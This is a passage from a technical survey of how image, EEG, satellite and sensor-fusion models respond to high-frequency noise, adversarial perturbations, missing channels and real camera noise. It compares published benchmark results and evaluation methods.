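The PGD-trained network did best under both high-frequency noise and PGD, but otherwise accuracy in one test didn't track accuracy in the other. Training on painted styles raised accuracy by 17.5 points under the noise and by about one point under PGD. The edge-drawing teacher lowered accuracy by almost 9 points under the noise and raised it slightly under PGD. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between the two gains from painted styles is hard to dismiss.

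The two measures also gave different results when Kihara and colleagues retrained the ordinary and event-taught networks with a stronger modern training recipe. The event-taught network still lost less accuracy to high-frequency noise, 21 points compared with 25, but it no longer had an advantage under PGD. Its accuracy averaged 16.3% over three attack budgets, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary network.

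Robustness to high-frequency noise did not carry over to ordinary noise. On the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, the event-taught network was about as accurate as the ordinary network, or worse. Kihara and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise covers all frequencies, including the low and middle ones that the event-taught network uses to find outlines. If the low and middle bands end at 30% of the maximum frequency, as in their analysis, they contain about 9% of the energy of independent noise. If their explanation is right, this 9% affects the network much more than the other 91%.

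The same network did better than the ordinary one in fog but worse under strong contrast reduction. The fog result is unexpected under Yin and colleagues' account, because this network relies less on fine detail. Relying less on fine detail therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy in fog, and what the network uses instead seems to matter.

Comparisons between frequency bands in this study need care because Kihara and colleagues filtered noise of a fixed initial strength, and their formula doesn't rescale it afterwards. The highest band covers 19% of the frequency plane, while the band between 10% and 20% of the maximum frequency covers only 3%, so noise in the highest band has about 2.5 times the L2 norm. Differences between one network's scores on different bands therefore reflect both the amount of noise and its pattern. Two networks can still be compared on the same band, since both face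 the same amount of noise. The amount matters greatly. Halving the strength and changing the band from a square ring to a round one reduced the accuracy losses by a factor of roughly 100.

### Patterns that repeat across the image

Some regular patterns cause far more errors than independent noise of similar size. Yin and colleagues found single waves that raised error rates on ImageNet above 90% while leaving the content of the photographs recognisable. For comparison, the waves in their ImageNet heat map had an L2 norm of 15.7, which on a 224×224 channel changes each pixel by at most about 0.1. Independent noise with the same norm has σ = 0.07.

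The way convolutional networks apply filters suggests why. A filter in the first layer of a ResNet-50 covers 7×7 pixels. If its 49 weights in one channel have equal size, the effects of a striped pattern that matches their signs add up over all 49 pixels. Independent changes of the same size mostly cancel, leaving a typical total one-seventh as large. The network applies the same filter across the whole image, so the stripes produce strong responses at many positions. In a purely linear network, the responses to bright and dark stripes would largely cancel when later layers averaged over positions. ReLU removes the negative responses, so the positive ones accumulate.

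Many image networks learn striped filters of this kind, so a pattern that disturbs one network has a good chance of disturbing another. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) uses this idea to build attacks from formulas that computer-graphics artists developed for drawing textures such as wood and marble. Gabor noise scatters many small patches of stripes over the image. Perlin noise blends random slopes into smooth, cloud-like or swirling shapes. A few parameters, such as the width and direction of the stripes, control each pattern.

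The attacks had an L∞ budget of 16/255, so no value changed by more than about 0.06. They caused errors in three ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-50) and in YOLO v3, a network that locates objects in a scene. The paper tests both patterns fitted to a single image and universal patterns, which the attacker adds unchanged to every image. A universal pattern drawn at random needs no queries to the model. Fitting a pattern needs some, but the search is small because Gabor noise has four parameters, whereas an Inception v3 input has 268,203 values.

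Procedural noise with randomly drawn parameters is a noise baseline, but it becomes a gradient-free attack once the tester keeps the setting that causes the most errors. The Fourier waves also become an attack when the tester picks the worst frequency from a heat map, because that choice uses the model's errors. Square Attack's opening stripes are also a random pattern, and they cause many of the attack's errors by themselves.

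### Which differences the covariance theorem predicts

The covariance theorem predicts the effect of Gaussian noise from the noise's covariance and the model's gradient at the nearest point of the boundary. Near a flat boundary, a wave of length v changes the score by v times the gradient's component along that wave, so a Fourier heat map roughly shows which frequencies the gradient contains. The theorem can therefore explain why a network withstands noise in one frequency band but fails under noise of the same length in another, and why two networks rank differently in different bands. It also predicts the result of the white-pixel test, where concentrating the noise made little difference.

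The theorem applies to an already trained network, so we can't use it to predict how training on one noise will change the gradient, or whether the benefit will extend to another noise. If the boundary is flat, the benefit should transfer well between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, since both are independent across pixels. The chance-level result of Geirhos and colleagues goes against this expectation, unless the reduced contrast of their uniform-noise images mainly caused it.

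The theorem doesn't cover fog because fog doesn't average to zero, and fog noise shows how much that can matter even when the strength at every frequency matches fog's. The difference in how well MNIST networks tolerate specks and grain must come from the curved or stepped parts of their decision boundaries, which a single gradient doesn't describe. The way responses to repeated stripes build up also depends on ReLU, so a gradient measured at one point may understate the damage a regular pattern can do.

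## Experiments that remove whole channels

A dead sensor removes all the signal from its channel, whereas noise usually leaves some. Whatever value replaces the missing readings affects the whole channel. Researchers have removed electrodes, satellite bands and vehicle sensors to measure how much model performance suffers, and a few have also attacked the same models with PGD or used it to train them.

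### What a lost channel does inside a network

If the red-channel weights of a filter in the first layer of a convolutional network add up to 0.5, and red values average 0.5, filling the red channel with zeros lowers the filter's response by 0.25 on average at every position in the image. If the stored standard deviation in the following batch normalisation layer is 0.1, the shift is 2.5 standard deviations, and ReLU may then output zero across the whole image. Unlike the effects of Gaussian noise, this shift doesn't cancel when later layers average over many positions.

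The network also loses the information in the channel, which matters only if the other channels don't repeat it. Retraining a model on fewer channels shows how much information was lost. *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) retrained satellite models on six spectral bands instead of 10 or 12, and most scores fell by only one or two points.

A model that loses channels without retraining can do worse than one trained on fewer channels. In *Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering*, Banville, Wood and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect neurological disease from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The models used 2, 6 or 21 channels. On clean recordings, six channels worked about as well as 21. But when white noise replaced six of the 21 channels, the 21-channel models did worse than models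 trained on two clean channels, even though 15 good channels remained. Most of the damage therefore probably came from how the models handled the bad channels.

Banville and colleagues point to the network's first spatial layer, which mixes the electrodes' signals with fixed weights. If one mixture relies mainly on an electrode that fails, the fault passes to every later step that uses that mixture. A similar problem occurs in models that combine images with other data. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026), models that lost their images at test time generally did worse than models trained without images. The gap tended to be larger in designs that mix the two kinds of data more closely.

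Clean accuracy doesn't show how much a model relies on each channel. *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (2023) compared neural networks that classify overhead images using colour and near-infrared light. Networks that combined the two late relied far more on near-infrared than those that combined them early, although their accuracy was almost identical.

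A small-budget attack doesn't test for this reliance either. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can move a mid-grey value only 6% of the way to zero, so every channel stays almost intact. PGD might find no errors in a model that always fails without red, and it might defeat a model that ignores red. Raising the budget wouldn't help, because a budget large enough to blank a mid-grey channel would also let the attacker turn any image solid grey.

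### How the fill value changes the result

Replacing a channel with a constant removes the same information whatever the constant is, so any difference in results between constants comes only from how the model reacts to the value. A good example is MuViS-C, the benchmark in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark makes one channel fail at a time across nine datasets, and tests models that estimate one quantity, such as heart rate or tyre temperature, from 6 to 33 other sensor channels.

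When Brandt and colleagues replaced a channel with its training average, the error of an ordinary transformer rose by 72%, averaged over channels and datasets. When they held the channel at a constant value up to three standard deviations above its average, the error rose by 153%. For a transformer trained with randomly missing channels, the error rose by 3% and 73%, respectively. Missing channels had been filled with the average during training, so this transformer had learned to handle that value but not the others.

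The effect of filling a channel with zeros depends on whether the tester does it before or after the data are standardised. Many image models standardise the red channel by subtracting a mean of 0.485 and dividing by 0.229. A zero inserted before this step reaches the network as −2.1, far below average, while a zero inserted afterwards equals the average. MuViS-C data are already standardised, so filling a channel with zeros sets it to its average, which is the milder change.

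Filling missing channels with their training averages can improve accuracy considerably, even without retraining. *Random Channel Ablation for Robust Hand Gesture Classification with Multimodal Biosignals* (2024) tested gesture recognition on two people wearing several kinds of sensor. Accuracy was 92.2% with all channels present. With four missing, an ordinary classifier scored 69.8%, and filling them with averages raised this to 86.5%.

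Other methods estimate the missing signal. *ModalPatch* (2026) uses data from earlier moments to predict the features of a missing camera or lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Adding it to several object detectors raised their average detection score by 4.7 points when 10% of the sensor data were missing and by 11.1 points when 30% were missing. In tests by Banville and colleagues, interpolation from neighbouring electrodes helped only slightly, probably because their models had only four or six electrodes.

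A model may also need a signal that data are missing, because zero can be a real measurement. *MEOX* (2026), a model for satellite data, accepts a mask that marks missing patches. It scored 1.5 to 7.1 points higher with the correct mask than with zeros alone, and the gain was largest when the most data were missing. Reports of channel dropout tests should therefore also state whether the model receives a mask.

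### Lost electrodes and PGD on the same network

In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) applied channel dropout, Gaussian noise and PGD to EEGNet, a small convolutional network that identifies which of four movements a person is imagining. Bindra trained it on one recording session from each of nine people and tested it on another. Its clean accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

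| Test | Strength 0.10 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (strength = budget) | 48.5% | 33.7% | 17.2% |
| Gaussian noise (strength = σ) | 56.8% | 43.3% | 28.5% |
| Channel dropout (strength = share of channels) | 43.8% | 35.0% | 30.7% |

PGD and channel dropout give almost the same accuracy at a strength of 0.25, but this is a coincidence, because the two strengths are measured in different units. Removing 10% of the channels, about two of the 22 electrodes, already lowers accuracy by 16 points. Removing more brings accuracy closer to guessing, because the network has less evidence to use. PGD adds misleading evidence, so it can push accuracy well below guessing, to 3% with a budget of 1.

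Channel dropout and Gaussian noise can be compared at the same L2 length. Bindra standardised the recordings, so their squared values average about 1. If missing channels are set to zero, removing a quarter of them typically changes the input by the same L2 length as adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. The network scored 35.0% with the missing channels and 28.5% with the noise, so concentrating the disturbance in whole channels did no extra harm here. The size of the disturbance largely explains the early losses under channel dropout.

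Bindra also ran PGD on two older types of EEG decoder, but tested only EEGNet with missing channels. The results therefore can't show whether the two tests rank decoders in the same order.

### Satellite bands and vehicle sensors

Hyperspectral images record light in many narrow bands. *See the Future, Classify the Present* (2026) set randomly chosen bands to zero in five datasets. Its classifier's accuracy ranged from 88.8% to 99.3% with 10% of the bands missing, and from 79.3% to 96.9% with 30% missing. The increase from 10% to 30% lowered accuracy by about 12 points on one dataset but only about 2 on another.

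Removing bands at random is a fairly gentle test for multi-band images because neighbouring bands record similar light. When 30% of the bands are missing, only about 9% of the missing bands have both neighbours missing too. A fault that removed a continuous block of bands could do much more damage.

The choice of score can change whether losing a channel looks harmful. When *MEOX* lost one of its two radar streams, the overlap between its predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, rose from 30.5% to 31.8%, but the share of pixels it labelled correctly fell from 61.5% to 59.6%. It improved on several rare classes and got worse on common ones such as water and trees.

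In systems that combine sensors, the effect depends heavily on which sensor fails. *MambaFusion* (2026), an object detector for vehicles, kept 85.2% of its average precision without cameras but only 67.3% without lidar. In *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested five networks that use a colour camera, a depth camera, an event camera and lidar to label every pixel of simulated street scenes. They replaced the data from missing sensors with zeros and tried all 15 combinations of working sensors. The table shows the average overlap score. The last column is for light Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise with all four sensors working; the event camera received only the salt-and-pepper noise.

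| Network | All sensors | One lost, mean | One lost, worst | Light noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.3 | 51.6 | 22.9 | 35.2 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.9 | 51.2 | 16.2 | 5.5 |
| MAGIC | 66.1 | 58.4 | 42.8 | 24.0 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.3 | 58.5 | 41.2 | 33.1 |
| StitchFusion | 68.2 | 56.5 | 33.7 | 24.9 |

Removing the depth camera always caused the largest drop. In Liao and colleagues' results, CMNeXt lost 43 points without depth and 15 without colour, yet they conclude that it relies too much on the colour camera.

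Losing lidar or the event camera changed every network's score by less than 0.1 points. With lidar as the only working sensor, no network scored above 3, so the networks had apparently learned to make little use of it. The small change from losing lidar is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

CMNeXt performed best under light noise but second worst without the depth camera. A noise test would therefore have been a poor predictor of how well these networks perform when a sensor is missing.

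### Trying every combination

A satellite image with 13 spectral bands can lose three of them in

13 × 12 × 11 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 286 ways.

If each of the 13 bands either works or doesn't, there are 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 non-empty sets of working bands, including the complete set. With 5,000 test images and a model that processes 1,000 images a second, testing every three-band loss takes about 24 minutes, and testing all 8,191 sets takes about 11 hours. Gradient masking can't hide an error because the tests don't use gradients.

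The mean accuracy over all combinations of a given number of missing channels is an average-case result, and the lowest accuracy is an exact worst-case result. Unlike PGD, an exhaustive search can't miss an error, but its result holds only for the chosen fill value, number of missing channels and test images.

Worst-case accuracy can be measured in two ways. The tester can report the lowest accuracy under any one combination of missing channels, or count an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every combination. Suppose that losing any one of the 13 bands causes errors on 2% of the images, with different images affected each time. The lowest accuracy is then only 2 points below clean accuracy, but 26% of the images fail under at least one loss. The second measure, like adversarial robustness, takes the worst case for each image. The first is more useful for deciding which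 sensor needs a backup.

Evaluators should report the mean and the worst combination together. In Liao and colleagues' results, StitchFusion is 2 points behind MAGIC when averaged over failures of one sensor at a time, but 9 points behind when the depth camera fails. The worst result alone would not show that two of the four sensors could fail with almost no effect. Brandt and colleagues found a similar contrast on one air-quality dataset. The error of a transformer trained with PGD rose by 7% on average over all faults and severities, but even at the lowest severity, at least one fault in a single channel made the model no better than always predicting the average.

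A plain average over 15 combinations doesn't account for how likely each loss is, so losing three sensors counts as much as losing one. Liao and colleagues therefore also calculate an expected score in which each sensor fails independently with probability p. StitchFusion scores higher than MAGIC++ at p = 0.05 (65.8 to 65.5) but lower at p = 0.2 (58.0 to 59.2). Real failures may not be independent, for instance if two sensors share a cable.

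Published tests often cover only part of this range. *ChanSFormer* (2026), a model for eight-channel microscope images of cells, reports the average accuracy over all channel combinations of each size. ChanSFormer beat a competing model by 0.2 to 3.7 points when two to seven channels were available. The worst combination of each size could also be found from the same runs. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) removed bands from EuroSAT, a set of 13-band satellite images, one at a time until six were gone, and repeated this five times. That covers at most 30 of the 4,095 combinations of one to six bands, so the lowest accuracy among them may be well above the true minimum.

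Testing every combination of missing channels becomes impractical as the number of channels grows. A recording with 22 electrodes can lose three in 1,540 ways, which is still manageable, but an image with 100 bands can lose ten in about 17 trillion ways. For a linear model, the tester can instead rank the channels by their contribution to the score and remove the largest contributors. This ranking isn't reliable for a neural network, because the effect of losing one channel can depend on which others remain. Removing the most damaging channel at each step takes little compute but may miss the worst combination.

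### Training with missing channels

Developers can prepare a model for lost channels by removing channels at random during training, a method called channel dropout. In the gesture study, this raised accuracy with four missing channels to 90.5%, compared with 86.5% for average filling, and had almost no effect on complete inputs. In *HeteroWear* (2026), which recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors, adding channel dropout to pretraining raised the score on complete inputs from 0.758 to 0.801. It also raised the share of that score kept after losing half the channels from 73.9% to 81.1%. The score on complete inputs may have improved partly because the test data came from a different set of devices, so practice with changing sensors was useful even when none were missing.

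Brandt and colleagues found a much larger penalty. They compared three training methods on the same transformer. The first, from *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (2024), chooses at random from all non-empty sets of working channels. The second is adversarial training with PGD. The third pretrains the network to reconstruct channels damaged by simulated faults: zeroed stretches, constant offsets and Gaussian noise. The table shows how each method changes the error relative to ordinary training, averaged over the nine datasets. Negative figures are improvements.

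| Test condition | Missing channels in training | PGD training | Simulated faults in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, clean inputs | +27% | +33% | +20% |
| One channel set to its average | −24% | −2% | −15% |
| One channel stuck at another value | −13% | −21% | −31% |
| Constant offset in one channel | −2% | −17% | −28% |
| Gaussian noise in one channel | +30% | −3% | +1% |
| All ten kinds of fault | +10% | −3% | −11% |

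Training with missing channels worked best when a channel was set to its average value, while PGD training hardly helped. Brandt and colleagues report that PGD training cut the relative rise in error from 72% to 28%, but this is mainly because the PGD-trained network already had a higher error on clean inputs.

Training with missing channels may hurt performance so much because the method removes about half the channels on average, whereas the test removes only one. In the motorsport data, which have 22 channels, only about one training input in 180,000 would have had no more than one channel missing. A lower dropout rate might do less harm, but Brandt and colleagues did not test one.

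Training with missing channels lowers the average error over time only if channels fail often enough. For heart rate, it raised the error on complete inputs from 6.9 to 12.1 beats per minute and lowered the error with one lost channel from 15.1 to 13.2, so a channel must be missing more than about 73% of the time for the average error to fall. For tyre temperature, it raised the error on complete inputs from 3.8 to 4.7 degrees and lowered the error with a lost channel from 9.0 to 4.6, so the threshold is about 16%.

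Training with silent channels can make a model worse at handling noisy ones, as the 30% increase in the table shows. A constant channel is easy to recognise and ignore, but a noisy one still looks like a working sensor. Brandt and colleagues recommend pairing this training with a fault detector that replaces a bad channel with its average. The benefit depends on how reliably the detector finds the fault.

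Partial failures can be almost as harmful as complete ones. When Liao and colleagues set a quarter of the depth data to zero, MAGIC's score fell from 66.1 to 44.0, close to the 42.8 it scored with no depth data. In *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026), partly corrupted radio-tag signals sometimes did more harm than completely missing ones. But *MuteBench* (2026) found that losing whole types of sensor data did more damage than gaps within them on seven of nine datasets.

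Training on corrupted channels can prepare a network for faults that corrupt a channel without silencing it. Banville and colleagues mixed white noise into randomly chosen electrodes during training. Under the strongest noise, their networks lost 5.3% to 10.5% of accuracy on average, compared with at least 34.6% without this training. Adding a small module that reweights the electrodes for every few seconds of signal improved accuracy by a further 1.8% to 7.5%. But they drew the training and test noise from the same range of strengths, so these gains may not carry over to a different fault.

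## Tests with real sensor faults and real images

Software generated almost all of the noise and channel faults in the experiments so far. Real sensors produce noise through physical processes, and a camera alters that noise before the model receives the image. A score on synthetic noise is useful for deployment only if it predicts how well the model will do on images with real sensor noise.

### Where a camera's noise comes from

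Each pixel of a camera sensor converts light into electric charge. Light arrives as separate photons at random times, so the number a pixel detects varies from one exposure to the next. This variation is called photon shot noise. If the average is N photons, the standard deviation is √N, so the noise grows more slowly than the signal. For an average of 25 photons, the standard deviation is 5, or 20% of the signal, and for an average of 10,000 it is 100, or 1%. The electronics that measure the charge add read noise, which hardly depends on brightness.

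The usual formula for the two together, which *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024) uses for unprocessed video, is

variance = a·x + b,

where x is the noise-free pixel value, a sets the amount of shot noise and b is the variance of the read noise. If each detected photon raises the pixel value by a, a value of x corresponds to x/a photons. The variance of that count is also x/a, and converting the count back to pixel values multiplies its variance by a², which gives a·x.

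Measuring a and b for a particular camera takes little equipment. *Rawgment* (2022) describes photographing a colour chart in rapid bursts and computing the mean and variance of each pixel over time. A plot of variance against mean gives a straight line with slope a and intercept b. The line changes with the ISO setting, which controls how much the camera amplifies the signal. *Rawgment* uses one line for all colours because its measurements showed no significant difference between colours. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) instead fits separate values for red, blue and each of the two sets of green pixels.

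Some noise doesn't fit this formula. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) adds row noise, a random offset shared by a whole row of pixels, and allows for read noise that isn't normally distributed. Its model matched measurements from a Sony and a Nikon camera better than Gaussian noise did. Fixed-pattern noise comes from slight differences between pixels that stay the same from frame to frame. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) treats it as a constant for each pixel. The extreme cases are hot pixels, which leak so much charge that they look bright in the dark, and dead pixels, which don't respond to light.

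Independent Gaussian noise doesn't vary with brightness as real sensor noise does. Suppose a mid-grey value of 0.5 corresponds to 25 photons. Shot noise then has σ = 0.1 there, but only 0.04 in a darker area with a value of 0.08 (4 photons). The Gaussian test uses 0.1 in both places. This matters less for finished pictures than for raw data, because cameras brighten dark tones with a curve fairly close to a square root. After an exact square root, shot noise is about the same size at every brightness, roughly 0.07 in this example. Constant Gaussian noise approximates sensor noise worst in very dark areas, where read noise dominates and the curve amplifies it.

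Salt-and-pepper noise looks like hot and dead pixels, but software draws new positions for it in every image. At a rate of 0.1%, it corrupts a given pixel in about one frame in 1,000, while a dead pixel is wrong in every frame. Averaging 16 frames of a still scene cuts shot and read noise to a quarter but leaves fixed-pattern noise unchanged. A system that combines predictions over a second of video may therefore handle salt-and-pepper noise well but a permanent fault badly. A tester can simulate the permanent fault by drawing the bad positions once, using them for the whole test set, and repeating the test for many simulated cameras.

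### What processing does to the noise

Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. The simplest method fills a missing red value between two red pixels with their average. Even if the sensor noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the noise in that average has a correlation of 0.71 with the noise in each measured value. A dead red pixel also alters the red values at the eight pixels around it, so it becomes a coloured blot three pixels wide unless the camera corrects it first.

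Later steps spread the noise further. If a camera reduces noise by replacing each value with the average of a 3×3 window, independent noise falls to a third of its size, but the noise in adjacent pixels then has a correlation of 0.67 because their windows share six of nine pixels. JPEG compression rounds the strengths of wave patterns within 8×8 blocks, so each rounding error affects all 64 pixels in a block. Independent Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise leave out these correlations.

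A camera's processing can smooth fine sensor grain into soft blotches, which have more of their energy at low frequencies. In Yin and colleagues' heat maps, networks trained on Gaussian noise or on attacks did slightly worse than an ordinary network at the lowest frequencies. Their advantage on noise that is independent from pixel to pixel may therefore shrink when a camera has smoothed the noise.

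Resizing also reduces noise. Shrinking a photograph from 4,032 to 224 pixels across averages about 18×18 pixels into one, which reduces independent noise by a factor of 18. To leave σ = 0.1 in the small picture, the original would need independent noise with σ = 1.8, more than the whole range from black to white. Noise tests on small images may therefore be much harsher than ordinary photography, although shrinking removes less correlated noise, and a model that examines full-size crops doesn't benefit from this averaging.

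Testers can include these processing steps by adding noise to the raw camera data first. The benchmark in *RAW-Adapter* (2025) simulates sensor noise, sensor damage, blur and bad weather in the raw data of two image sets, one for object detection and one for labelling every pixel.

### Whether synthetic scores carry over to new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the largest early comparison with real data. It tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 kinds of corruption, PGD attacks and several sets of unmodified photographs or video frames.

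More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on new photographs from its accuracy on the original test set, using 78 models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the original test set).

If ordinary models that score 80% on the original set typically score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the original set and 70% on the new one has ρ = 2 points.

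Models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the ImageNet test set, had a correlation of 0.24 with their effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with their effective robustness to PGD attacks. Effective robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% of the variation between models, and effective robustness to PGD attacks accounted for almost none.

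Attack tests were more informative on video, where Taori and colleagues scored each model on the worst frame among close neighbours that look nearly identical to people. Of all the synthetic tests, robustness to attacks correlated most strongly with robustness to these small changes. This is not very surprising, because both tests measure the worst case. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on the two video sets. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary versions, because they started from lower accuracy.

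None of these photograph sets isolates sensor noise. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in which pictures people chose, and a model's tolerance of image noise has no obvious connection to that difference. The low correlations are good evidence against using corruption scores to measure general robustness, but they provide little evidence about how models perform with noisy cameras.

### Driving in bad weather and at night

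Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result for driving scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took models trained to label every pixel of clear street scenes and tested them on the 15 common corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the average score under corruptions correlated at 0.76 with the score on ACDC. They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models.

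| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The 0.76 isn't comparable with the 0.24 for ImageNetV2, because Agnihotri and colleagues did not subtract the effect of accuracy on clear scenes. A more accurate model would probably score higher on both tests even if neither measured robustness. This may not matter to someone choosing between models, since a high score in real snow is useful whatever its cause. The correlation also reflects only how the models rank, so it doesn't show how far any model's score will fall at night.

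The result for night may be weak because the benchmark's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, while night makes them darker and usually noisier. The study does not report a separate correlation between the Gaussian noise score and the night score, which would have tested sensor noise more directly.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger study that includes the ACDC comparison, also attacked its models. Three gradient-based attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 reduced nearly all of the pixel-labelling models to scores close to zero, so those scores could not be used to rank the models or predict which would do best in real snow. L2 attacks left enough accuracy to compare models, and the results correlated positively but not strongly with the worst corruption score. The study did not compare its attack results with ACDC, so Taori and colleagues' work remains the more direct evidence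 on whether attacks or corruptions better predict errors on real images.

### Photographs taken under controlled conditions

Another approach is to photograph the same images repeatedly under different lighting and camera settings. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built a data set called ImageNet-ES by displaying 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and taking 202,000 photographs of them. They switched the room lights on and off and varied ISO, shutter speed and aperture.

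They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways to test whether synthetic training helps with real photographs. The augmented training used simple colour edits, AugMix, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through altered neural networks.

| Fine-tuning | Original images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Synthetic augmentations | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
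| Half real photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half real photographs, with augmentations | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The synthetic augmentations raised accuracy by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but lowered it by half a point on real photographs, a difference too small to mean much. Training on real photographs raised accuracy on real test photographs by 6.2 points, but both sets came from the same camera, room and screen, so part of that gain may be specific to the set-up.

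In the same study, however, a published ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% over all manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Baek and colleagues also list a larger pretraining set for that model, so the augmentations may not explain the whole difference.

ImageNet-ES is also a poor test of noise alone. Across its test settings, ISO changes brightness by a factor of 64, shutter speed by 250 and aperture by about 10. The brightest setting is therefore about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, and many errors must come from pictures that are almost black or almost white. Slow shutters and wide apertures can also add blur. A tester could isolate noise by comparing ISO 250 at 1/4 of a second with ISO 16,000 at 1/256 of a second. Both give the same brightness, but the second uses 1/64 of the light, so its shot noise is eight times as large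 relative to the signal.

The choice of camera settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 32.2% with automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting, while the strongest model tested, DINOv2-g, scored 84.3% with automatic exposure. This led to *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), which introduces Lens, a method that picks the exposure giving the model's most confident prediction. The paper also introduces ImageNet-ES Diverse, a data set of 192,000 photographs of printed pictures rather than pictures on a screen. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), which uses both data sets to study models that combine images and text, reports that ImageNet-ES Diverse has six lighting conditions, up from two in the earlier data set.

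### When the photographing method decides the result

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues checked ImageNet-ES Diverse by reprinting and rephotographing 20 of its 1,000 source images. They made small and large prints, photographed each with a wide and a closer view, and tested the same 12 models on every version. The table gives accuracy with automatic exposure.

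| Photographs of the same 20 images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with augmentations | ResNet-152 | Mean of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released data set | 11.7% | 26.0% | 9.0% | 28.4% |
| Small print, wide view | 20.0% | 64.3% | 33.7% | 53.9% |
| Small print, closer view | 30.0% | 61.0% | 49.0% | 60.9% |
| Large print, wide view | 70.0% | 71.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Large print, closer view | 71.3% | 71.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |

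Printing the pictures larger raised the average from 53.9% to 86.3% with the same camera and lights. It also changed the ranking of the models. The ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment beat the larger ResNet-152 by 31 points on small prints in the wide view but lost to it by 15 points on large ones. Training on synthetic corruptions seems to have helped a great deal when printing had destroyed fine detail but hardly at all otherwise. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 20 images, but a tester who used only small prints could have chosen a different model to deploy than one who used only large prints.

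The advantage of Lens also disappeared. On the released photographs, Lens scored 49.0% against 28.4% for automatic exposure, but automatic exposure was slightly ahead in all four new versions. Automatic exposure also did better on real objects (62.5% to 51.4%), although that test covered only four objects under three lighting conditions. Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause because the original procedure isn't fully public. They suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the white page around each print, which would leave the picture too dark.

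### Robots and models that combine images with text

ImageNet-ES includes some real-camera results for models that combine images with text. The accuracy of OpenCLIP-h, trained on two billion captioned images, fell from 94.7% on the original images to 79.1% with automatic exposure, while an ordinary ResNet-50 fell much further, from 86.3% to 32.2%. OpenCLIP-h has about 24 times as many weights as the ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on text. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, its accuracy ranged from 42.7% on the released photographs to 95.0% on the large prints.

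Many recent robot controllers, called vision-language-action models, are built on models of this kind. They turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most noise tests of these controllers run in simulators, so both the scene and the noise are synthetic. *StableVLA* (2026) reports how often a controller completed four groups of simulated tasks when software added Gaussian noise to its camera images.

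| Task group | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| Goals | 97.2% | 90.6% | 67.8% | 41.8% |
| Spatial relations | 72.2% | 71.4% | 50.6% | 9.4% |
| Long tasks | 93.2% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 3.4% |

Impulse noise gave results within 4 points of these in every case. The same noise at severity 5 lowered results by 13 points on the object tasks and 90 on the long ones, so a robot's noise score means little unless the task is specified. Long tasks may suffer more because errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of an error that the robot can't recover from, it finishes only 37% of the time, even though a 1% error rate would look excellent for an image classifier.

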